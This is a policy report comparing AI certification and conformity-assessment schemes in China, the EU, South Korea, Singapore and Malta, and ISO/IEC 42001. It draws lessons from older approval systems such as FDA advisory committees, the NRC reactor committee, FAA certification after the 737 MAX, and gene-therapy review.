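In China, anyone who offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must first assess its security and file it with the internet regulator. The same condition already applied to recommendation algorithms from March 2022, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The provider does the assessment itself or pays someone else to do it, then submits the results through its local cyberspace office. Officials have reportedly also put their own questions to models before accepting a filing, so the procedure works much more like an approval than its name suggests. An app that only calls a model somebody else has filed is registered separately with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

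The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, describes what to assess. It is formally voluntary but was written to support filing. The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider builds three question banks and tests the service on samples from them.

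| What the test checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Because of the last test, a service cannot pass by refusing anything that sounds political. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and heroic martyrs.

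These pass marks make services comparable, but they are fairly loose. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The 90% mark also applies to the total, so a service can pass despite doing very badly on one subject. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 on gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A service could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5%. The provider also writes the questions, and the standard controls their number and subject much more tightly than their difficulty.

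The standard also covers how providers train and run their models. They may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". They must train and assess the people who label data, and those people may not review their own labels. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft these rules and must follow them. CSET doubts that the stricter rules can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

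By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had been filed by the end of 2025, including 446 that year. Providers therefore filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the figures don't count models or companies. An app must display its model's name and its filing or registration number. The regulator publishes a list of filed services, but not test scores or the number of services it turned away, so outsiders can't work out a pass rate.

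### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most providers will do this without an outside assessor. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which procedure applies to each kind of system. For every high-risk use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider follows "internal control", which doesn't involve a notified body.

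The vendor of the housing-benefit program would therefore assess its own product. It would check that its quality management system complies with the Act, compare the program's technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it had developed the program as the file describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the program in the EU database. The technical file covers the program's purpose, design, training data, test results, risks and human oversight arrangements. The vendor has to keep it for ten years in case the authorities ask for it, but claimants can't read it.

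For biometric systems, the provider can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the safety law for those products, with the AI Act's requirements added.

Jacobs and three colleagues, including Kuch and Kirmes, criticise this borrowing from other laws. If lawmakers never required outside assessment of a type of product because they considered it harmless before it contained AI, it stays outside the high-risk rules even if the AI makes it dangerous. Vehicles are not subject to any conformity assessment under the AI Act. The researchers have a professional stake in outside assessment, but the gap follows directly from the text of the law. The EU's July amendment could widen the differences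 between products, because it lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product's own law already gives equal protection.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that gives providers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards for high-risk AI systems. As of 21 October 2026, only one had become a harmonised standard and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). That standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

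EN 18286 helps a provider show that it manages quality as Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates considerably in saying that "this standard changes everything". Providers still have no harmonised standard for how accurate their systems, or how representative their data, must be. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 whether or not the other standards are ready, because legislators chose fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

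Notified bodies are also behind schedule. Each country needs an authority to designate them and another to police the market, and the deadline for appointing both was August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 countries had done so, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. In November, six countries still had no supervisory authority and ten had made only a provisional choice, according to a Politico report cited in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

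The testing company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for biometric AI systems. A laboratory also needs a government to designate it before it can act as a notified body. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks designation under the AI Act might not start until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess every medical device that requires assessment.

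The two delays make each other worse. If the standards for biometric systems aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, providers can't choose internal control, and more of them will have to queue for the few notified bodies.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act and the CAT mark

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI by field, including medical care, hiring, lending and decisions about eligibility for public services, so it would probably cover the housing-benefit program. A business must check beforehand whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. For a high-impact system, the business must manage risks, arrange human oversight, and be able to explain the system's results as far as the technology allows.

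The Act encourages certification without requiring it. A business should "endeavour" to have a high-impact system certified and to assess its effect on basic rights, and public bodies should favour products that have been through these steps. This gives vendors that hope to sell to the government some reason to comply, but those that sell only to private companies have much less. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

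The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, offers the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). On 15 May 2026 TTA gave its first CAT award for AI governance to Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. DigitalToday reports that TTA examined decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management. In Gyeonggi the governor has final responsibility for AI, a committee advises, an AI bureau coordinates the work and each department carries it out.

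TTA took its criteria from ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how the leaders of an organisation should govern its use of AI. The standard gives guidance but no pass marks, so TTA had to judge how much was enough to pass. If Gyeonggi later bought the housing-benefit program, the certificate would be evidence that somebody in the province was responsible for it, but claimants could not use it to learn the program's false-alarm rate.

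The Korean Standards Association has a different scheme, AI+, which covers products as well as organisations. *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) reports that auditors visit the company to inspect its quality management, and a separate testing firm measures the product's accuracy and other qualities. This is closer to what the welfare office needs, although the office would still have to find out which data the firm used.

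### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. It covers 11 principles:

- transparency
- explainability
- repeatability
- safety
- security
- robustness
- fairness
- data governance
- accountability
- human agency and oversight
- inclusive growth, and social and environmental well-being

For each principle, the company answers questions about its process and cites supporting documents. The original toolkit adds technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. The fairness test compares error rates between groups, the explainability test estimates which inputs most affect the model's output, and the robustness test checks how much accuracy falls when someone distorts the inputs. The other eight principles have only process checks.

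The company runs the AI Verify toolkit on its own computers, so it doesn't have to give anyone confidential data. It can also keep the resulting report private. AI Verify sets no ethical thresholds and doesn't certify that a system is safe or unbiased. For the housing-benefit program, the report might show that false alarms were twice as common in one group as in another, and the office would have to decide whether to accept that.

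The first toolkit handled models that classify things or predict numbers, so it suited a program that ranks claims but not a chatbot. Singapore has since added tools for testing language models and extended the process checks to generative AI. It also ran the pilot of outside testing that showed how much human judgement such tests need.

Nobody knows how many systems have been through AI Verify, because anyone can download the toolkit and use it without telling Singapore's government. The government said in 2023 that more than 50 companies were interested in the pilot version, but they had not necessarily all finished testing a product.

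### Malta's certificate

Malta wanted to become "the Ultimate AI Launchpad". The Malta.AI Taskforce's *Malta* (2019) described what it called the world's first national AI certification programme, due to start that October. The certificate would show customers that a company had developed its system ethically, transparently and responsibly. The framework behind the programme had four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

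The taskforce admitted that a reviewer would need more than this. It listed questions that the principles left open, such as how to define and measure bias, and who decides whether an AI system is justified in influencing someone's choices. It recommended "ethical-based reflection" with a wide group of people for such cases, but a company that pays for a certificate probably wants to know beforehand what it must do to pass.

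Malta built the programme on an existing law, passed mainly with blockchain in mind, for certifying "innovative technology arrangements". The Malta Digital Innovation Authority certified applicants and registered service providers, such as the auditors who examine a system.

Nothing suggests that many companies took part. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025) lists the scheme as voluntary and "Inactive – initiative complete", but doesn't give the number of certificates issued. The entry is not fully reliable, since it also classifies the scheme as a university degree programme. According to the entry, Malta reviewed the certification framework and then consulted on a new one based on risk. Because Malta is in the EU, vendors there will soon have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a voluntary national certificate would not replace them.

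### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies in any of these countries can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out those it considers irrelevant if it explains why. Outside auditors inspect records and interview staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

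Suppose the vendor of the housing-benefit program has this certificate. The auditor may have confirmed that the vendor measures false alarms, records the rate and has a manager approve it before release. If the manager approved a rate of 10%, the vendor followed its procedure, and the auditor has no basis for objecting because the standard sets no maximum rate. The auditor may never have looked at this program, because auditors examine a sample of a company's work. The vendor also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

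In January 2025, about 17 months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that Anthropic had procedures for assessing its models. The auditors couldn't have tested whether Fable 5's filters would stop Amazon's technique, because the filters didn't exist yet and the technique presumably didn't either.

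Such a certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company that logs complaints and reviews its own mistakes is more likely to notice that a program has started to fail. The EU's new standard, EN 18286, is more demanding in one respect, because it ties the management system to a provider's legal duties under the AI Act. But it too covers how an organisation works, while other standards cover how a particular system performs.

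### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it examines | Against what | Who checks | Compulsory before release | What the public sees | How many so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | A public generative AI service and how its provider trains and runs it | National rules and a standard with pass marks | The provider or its contractor, then officials | Yes, if it can influence public opinion | Name and filing number | 1,245 filed, 955 registered |
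| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management | The AI Act, with one harmonised standard | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | From December 2027 | CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, a database entry | Not yet required |
| South Korea's CAT | An organisation, in Gyeonggi's case | ISO/IEC 38507, in Gyeonggi's case | TTA | No | The award | First governance award in May 2026 |
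| Singapore's AI Verify | A system and the process behind it | 11 principles, no pass marks | The company or a tester it chooses | No | Whatever the company publishes | Unknown |
| Malta's programme | An AI system and the controls around it | Ethical principles and technical guidance | Registered auditors and a state authority | No | A certificate | Unknown, inactive by 2025 |

### Ethics as well as safety

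All five schemes cover some ethical issues. AI Verify covers the most, but it sets no thresholds, so it mainly helps a company describe what it has done. China's standard has firm thresholds, and nine of its 31 risks concern discrimination. But it also requires political censorship, so a service can fail for criticising the government as well as for insulting women. A foreign buyer can't tell from a filing number how much of the result concerns harm to users.

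The AI Act turns ethical concerns into engineering requirements, such as checking data for bias and designing systems so that people can oversee them. The provider doesn't have to show that the use itself is a good idea. Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system must separately assess its impact on fundamental rights, so the welfare office would have to consider how the system affects its claimants' rights even if the vendor had affixed the CE mark. In South Korea, businesses only have to try to assess such effects.

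None of the five schemes does much to address the dangers that AISI tests for. China's list of risks doesn't mention biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, although an assessor could perhaps fit them under prohibited content. The EU and South Korea put safety duties on the developers of the largest models, but these are separate from the schemes compared here.

### Who gathers the evidence

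An assessor who relies on a company's documents can find gaps and contradictions in them, but may miss a problem that the company never looked for. Under the EU's internal control, nobody outside the company reviews even the documents before release. A notified body, by contrast, can obtain the training and test data, run its own tests if the company's are unconvincing and, as a last resort, examine the model itself. Most Annex III systems, including those that decide who gets a job interview or a benefit, will never undergo such an examination.

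In China the provider writes the questions and usually supplies the first set of answers, so the reliability of the evidence depends on the officials' own checks. AI Verify's software makes it harder to miscalculate a result, but the company still chooses the data. TTA itself evaluated Gyeonggi, but it assessed how the province organises its work. Of the Korean schemes, AI+ comes closest to providing independent evidence about a product, because a testing firm takes the measurements.

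Even an outside assessor may have agreed with the client on what to test. When Shin and colleagues compared AI+ with three programmes from other organisations in 2023, they found few common test items or procedures, and testers and clients mostly set the scope by agreement. Several of the researchers worked for TTA, which has a stake in certification, so their criticism is more convincing than their praise would have been. A buyer should ask for the list of tests as well as the certificate, and find out whether any tests were removed and by whom.

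### What is known about their effect

The most direct evidence comes from China, and it is discouraging. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results of this year's inspections of filed and registered AI services. 张 reports that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 services lacked proof that they had complied with the state's general cybersecurity scheme. Some leading developers had left the vetting and training of data labellers entirely to contractors and didn't check the contractors' work.

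These companies had already completed filing or registration, and the national standard covers the training of labellers in detail. Either the assessments missed the problems or the companies' practices got worse afterwards. The bureau also found that many businesses thought they had no duties of their own because they used a model that someone else had filed. It warned that filing is an entry procedure and doesn't prove that a service is safe.

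The 60% figure needs some caution because it comes without the number of companies inspected or an explanation of how the police chose them. If they went first to companies they already suspected, the rate among all providers would be lower. The police also run the general cybersecurity scheme, so they have some reason to stress that filing with another agency isn't enough.

They observed that most operators put their effort into making the model "say fewer wrong things" and had much weaker control over where data went. The standard has a similar emphasis, since its pass marks for a finished model all concern what the model says or refuses to say. It also has rules on personal data and security, but a company short of time will probably work first on whatever is scored.

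The other schemes offer less evidence. The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and South Korea's Act hasn't completed its first year. Singapore's toolkit may well have helped companies find faults in private, but no before-and-after results show how often. Malta's experience suggests that few companies seek a certificate if no law requires it and customers don't ask for it, although this is partly a guess without a count of applicants. Nobody has yet compared similar systems that did and didn't go through one of these schemes to see which caused less harm. China's count of 1,245 filings doesn't show whether its scheme reduced harm.

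### Whether one country accepts another's result

A valid conformity assessment will count in every EU member state, as will a notified body's certificate. A vendor in Portugal, for example, won't need a second assessment to sell its program to a German welfare office.

There is almost no mutual recognition among the five systems. Apple, for example, had to put its own AI features through China's procedure. Its Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). Likewise, a Chinese filing number does not help a company obtain the CE mark.

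The AI Act allows assessors outside the EU to act as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country. A laboratory in Seoul could then assess a Korean product for the European market, which would save the manufacturer time and money. But the laboratory would still apply European requirements, and a Korean certificate such as CAT would not replace its assessment.

Singapore has worked with NIST on a "crosswalk", a document that matches the process checks in AI Verify to the corresponding parts of NIST's risk management framework. Another crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001. These documents let a company reuse much of its paperwork, but they don't oblige anyone to accept the company's results.

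An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to use in other countries, because the standard is international and accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work. A buyer in Canada may well accept a certificate from an auditor in Japan, though only as evidence of how the vendor manages AI.

Shin and colleagues hoped that an international standard for the quality and trustworthiness of AI products would lead countries to recognise each other's certificates. Mutual recognition seems achievable for measurements such as how much a model's accuracy falls when its input is blurred, since a laboratory in one country can repeat a test from another. It is much less likely for requirements that depend on a country's politics. For example, China's regulator tests whether a chatbot upholds socialist core values, which European authorities have no reason to check, and it won't waive that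 test because a product has a CE mark.

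## What older approval systems show

Most of the AI schemes are too new to have much of a record, but experts have reviewed drugs, nuclear reactors, aircraft and gene-transfer trials for decades. Some of the failures led to long public inquiries.

| American system | What it covers | Who advises or checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug advisory committees | Selected drugs and safety questions | Outside experts, with patient, consumer and industry members | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
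| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reactor licence applications | Up to 15 technical experts | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Aircraft certification | Aircraft designs and their manufacture | Government engineers and authorised employees of the manufacturer | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, until 2019 | Trials that put new genes into people | Scientists, ethicists and lay members | National Institutes of Health (NIH) and FDA, then FDA alone from 1997 |

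### Drug advisory committees

The FDA can convene a committee of outside advisers on a drug. The committee almost always meets in public and usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. Zhang and colleagues' *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) examined 376 voting meetings on medical products from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from the advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

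That leaves about 21 cases in which the FDA was more lenient. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that in 12 of them the committee wanted a safety action, such as a new warning, that the agency did not take within a year. So the FDA was cautious about approving new products but seems to have been more reluctant to act on products already in use.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of drug committee votes from 2010 to 2021. A year after the votes on new drugs, the agency had held back 22 drugs that committees supported and approved eight that they opposed. By November 2022, five supported drugs were still unapproved and 20 opposed drugs were on the market. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days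 after a positive one, so many companies had presumably returned with better evidence. Drugs that a committee opposed were often approved later, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence.

High agreement doesn't prove that the committees changed many decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the answer it wants.

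The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a better test, because the agency and its advisers clearly disagreed. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. The company later found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale whose smallest step is half a point. The other trial showed no benefit.

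In November 2020, ten of the 11 committee members voted against aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The FDA approved it anyway the following June through accelerated approval, which accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is supposed to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was the removal of amyloid plaque from the brain. Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, note that nobody had asked the committee whether plaque was a suitable surrogate. The drug had reduced plaque by similar amounts in the failed trial and the successful one.

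*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year between the FDA and Biogen, the drug's maker. The FDA and Biogen also jointly wrote the briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee, which did not adequately represent the objections of the agency's own statisticians. The FDA switched to accelerated approval late and spent only three weeks reviewing the drug on that basis.

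Three committee members resigned, but their public advice and the trial data behind it still had an effect. Several large American health systems declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. A follow-up study had enrolled only 29 people when Biogen ended it. The drug left the market in 2024, according to *The many meanings of Alzheimer's disease and why they matter*. Published advice can still have an effect after the official decision-maker rejects it, if others can use it in their own decisions.

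Advisory review could work for AI that professional buyers must choose before it reaches the public. A welfare office could refuse an AI system after reading a critical opinion, as some hospitals refused aducanumab. Advisory review would work much less well for a chatbot that anyone can download, because no doctor or insurer has to agree first.

A surrogate endpoint also closely resembles a benchmark. A model's refusal rate on a set of dangerous questions may or may not predict how often it helps real criminals. Drug regulators can at least check a surrogate in trials that compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and the drug's composition stays the same. AISI's uplift studies use a similar design, but each covers one kind of task, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a longer trial ended.

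Committees can also lose influence when agencies consult them less often. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's drug advisory meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports only seven meetings in 2025, with the FDA rejecting the advice from three. If the true rate of disagreement had stayed at the previous five years' 16%, there would still be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven meetings, so the drop in meetings is stronger evidence of change. A senior official had argued that meetings on individual drugs were redundant and took too much work.

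The FDA held an advisory committee meeting on drugs on 30 April 2026, its first in nine months. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the panel voted 6–3 against one cancer drug and 7–1 for another. In September the FDA (2026) began a national campaign to recruit committee members, but it still chooses which drugs the committees review.

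### The reactor committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can review a new reactor without an invitation. In 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build Fermi-1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee reported internally that it had too little information to tell whether the reactor could operate safely. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, issued a conditional construction permit anyway.

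Nourbakhsh (2023) traces the committee's legal status partly to the resulting controversy. In 1957 Congress required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor, and required its reports to be published unless they contained classified information. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), the NRC's staff now reply to any committee recommendation with the changes they will make or their reasons for making none. If the staff and the committee still disagree, the commissioners decide.

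The committee has changed plant designs. In 1959 it could not conclude that a proposed plant at Piqua, Ohio, was free of "undue public hazard" without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. Its concerns about control rods at the Connecticut Yankee plant in 1964 led to design changes in large reactors. According to NRC's *ACRS History*, the committee also developed the first numerical safety goals for nuclear plants, which later became the basis for official policy. AI reviewers, who still lack agreed thresholds for most severe risks, could develop similar goals.

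Bowen and colleagues found that the committee's reviews made up only about 3–11% of the time spent licensing new reactors. Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC, and the researchers interviewed current and former committee members, so they may have heard more about the committee's successes than its failures. But the time estimate is easier to check than a general claim that the committee improved safety.

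Experience with older approval systems shows that a legal right to review and publish can make an advisory body hard to bypass even when its advice is not binding. AISI has no such right, which is why it could miss Mythos 5.1. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few developers, so one expert committee could plausibly review every important case.

The comparison is weaker on timing, expert knowledge and range of uses. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. A review that took 3–11% of that interval would last two and a half to nine days, about as long as AISI's automated tests. Reactor engineers can list many of the ways a core might overheat and calculate the consequences, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A reactor stays at one site and makes electricity, but different customers can use the same model for tasks as unlike as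 writing poems and attacking computer networks.

A regulator can narrow an advisory committee's role even when the committee is established by statute. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule limiting its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to the reviews that the agency thinks the law requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals, and it would lose the power to recommend new regulations and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

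The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most", and the committee's chairman supported it (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). There is a good case for skipping reviews of designs the NRC has already approved. Bowen and colleagues recommend allowing this, but would let the committee choose which cases to skip.

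The rule also excludes off-site emergency preparedness from the subjects the committee covers. This is an odd exclusion, because a 1966 committee report eventually led to the rules requiring nuclear plants to plan for emergencies. The NRC expects the whole rule to save about $390,000 a year. Two months before the NRC published the rule, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had asked the agency whether it had properly evaluated the combined effects of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

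### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA approves an aircraft's design through a type certificate and its manufacture through a production certificate. For decades it has let some of the manufacturer's employees do some of the compliance checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

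Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, partly because nobody had assessed it as one complete function.

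In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure from the company.

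An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary came to a milder conclusion in January 2020. It considered the certification system effective and wanted to keep delegation. These views are compatible if delegation works well for familiar parts, such as seats, and badly for new software whose importance the regulator hasn't grasped. A law passed in December 2020 takes roughly this approach. Manufacturers may still check their own work, but the FAA has to approve the people who do it. The FAA also may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how humans will react.

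A regulator can safely delegate checks only if it learns about important changes independently of the people seeking approval. This applies to AI because vendors will assess most high-risk systems themselves under the EU's AI Act. The mistaken assumption about pilots also resembles a welfare office's assumption that an officer with four minutes per claim will notice when one has been wrongly flagged.

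It is much easier to learn from mistakes in aviation than in AI. Airliner crashes are public, and investigators who don't work for the manufacturer recover the flight recorders. But if a program wrongly delays a family's rent money, the family may never learn that a program was involved. Aircraft also change slowly enough for engineers to trace each modification, although they can still lose track, as they did with the 737 MAX.

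The 737 MAX crashes also suggest a risk in countries accepting each other's AI assessments. Other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA to judge the aircraft, so the FAA's mistakes carried over into their approvals. China could ground the aircraft two days before the United States did because it had kept the power to make its own decision.

### Public review of gene transfer

In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they couldn't rule out creating a dangerous microbe. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October and issued safety guidelines in 1976. In the 1980s the committee began considering trials that put new genes into people. It published a list of questions for researchers in 1985 and then discussed proposed trials in public.

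The questions covered ethics as well as safety, including how researchers would choose patients and whether those patients would understand the risks. The committee also announced that it would not consider proposals to make genetic changes that people would pass on to their children, a limit that could not have come from testing whether a treatment was safe for one patient.

As trials became more common, researchers complained that they needed permission from both NIH and the FDA. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve trials, and the committee concentrated on discussing new kinds of trial in public. Two years later, Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had worried about injecting the virus that carried the new gene straight into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers had agreed to use another vein. According to Sheryl Gay Stolberg's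 reporting in the New York Times, the FDA later had them change back and nobody told the committee, so the trial no longer followed its advice. The other route might not have saved Gelsinger.

NIH then asked researchers about other trials that used the same type of virus. It learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which the researchers had promptly reported only 39. The committee could question proposals in public, but it depended on researchers to report what happened once the trials began.

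The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2013 that the committee review only exceptional trials. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed ending the committee's reviews altogether, arguing that the field had matured and that the reviews duplicated the FDA's work. NIH ended them in April 2019, renamed the committee and broadened its job to advising on emerging biotechnologies.

The committee's history suggests that public review is most valuable for the first cases of a new kind, and that a government can withdraw it as such cases become routine. For example, an AI committee could publicly discuss the first system that stops benefits without an officer's approval, and leave routine document checkers to ordinary testing.

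Deciding what counts as routine would be harder for AI. NIH ended the reviews almost 30 years after the first approved gene-therapy trial in 1990, and researchers followed individual patients throughout. A new model can gain an important ability within months, so an ordinary customer service agent might become a new kind of case after one update. Gelsinger was one of 18 volunteers who had consented to take part, even if they had not been told everything they should have been, while a chatbot can reach millions of people on its first day and affect others who never chose to use it. NIH could make its guidelines a condition of research grants, but the companies that build frontier models don't depend on public grants.

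### What makes certification credible

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws on a wider range of sectors, including cybersecurity, healthcare and sustainability. It concludes that effective schemes are transparent about their goals, methods and results, work across borders, and adapt when products change. The people who use or are affected by the product should help to design the scheme, because a certificate has little effect if customers don't recognise it, a problem Malta's AI certificate may have had.

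The unit warns that a more detailed certificate usually goes out of date sooner. A certificate for the welfare office's program could give the false-alarm rate to one decimal place, but the next retraining might make that number wrong. The unit suggests looking at a constantly changing system as a whole and continuing to monitor it. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much change should cancel a certificate.

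The unit noticed these features in established schemes. It doesn't compare those schemes with failed ones or measure which features reduced harm. It also praises aviation for sharing safety information, without discussing the 737 MAX. Aviation's record over many decades supports the praise, but transparency about accidents didn't guarantee that the FAA would hear about MCAS before the crashes.

### An FDA for AI

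Some researchers want to go beyond certification and require a licence. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a government agency has examined the evidence and given permission. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose requiring such approval to train models, release their weights and offer them through an online service. They suggest following the FDA's stages of drug development, so that the regulator would see a model several times before launch. Another possible pattern is the NRC's system, which requires separate permissions to build a reactor and to operate it.

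The best argument for approval regulation is that it makes the developer produce the evidence. The developer must demonstrate safety before it can earn anything, so it has a reason to pay for good tests, whereas an advisory tester must find a fault and then persuade the developer to act on it. Mark and Scher also argue that governments usually act only after a disaster. They note that the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and fear that waiting for a disaster before regulating advanced AI could be too late. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much tighter limits on AI development than most governments do.

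Their legal analysis is fairly encouraging for supporters. They expect American courts to accept approval requirements for models, because free-speech law probably doesn't protect a model's weights and a properly designed procedure would protect developers' rights. But Congress would have to pass a new law first. They also concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. At the FDA, the step from a favourable committee vote to an approval alone took a median of 74 days, most of the time between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1.

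Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise a more basic objection in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A regulator has to define the product it approves, which is hard when a developer, a cloud company and thousands of customers each change what a model does. The FDA also knows roughly what harms to look for in a drug trial, whereas nobody can yet list the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone estimate how likely they are. They don't rule out approval permanently, but think governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests.

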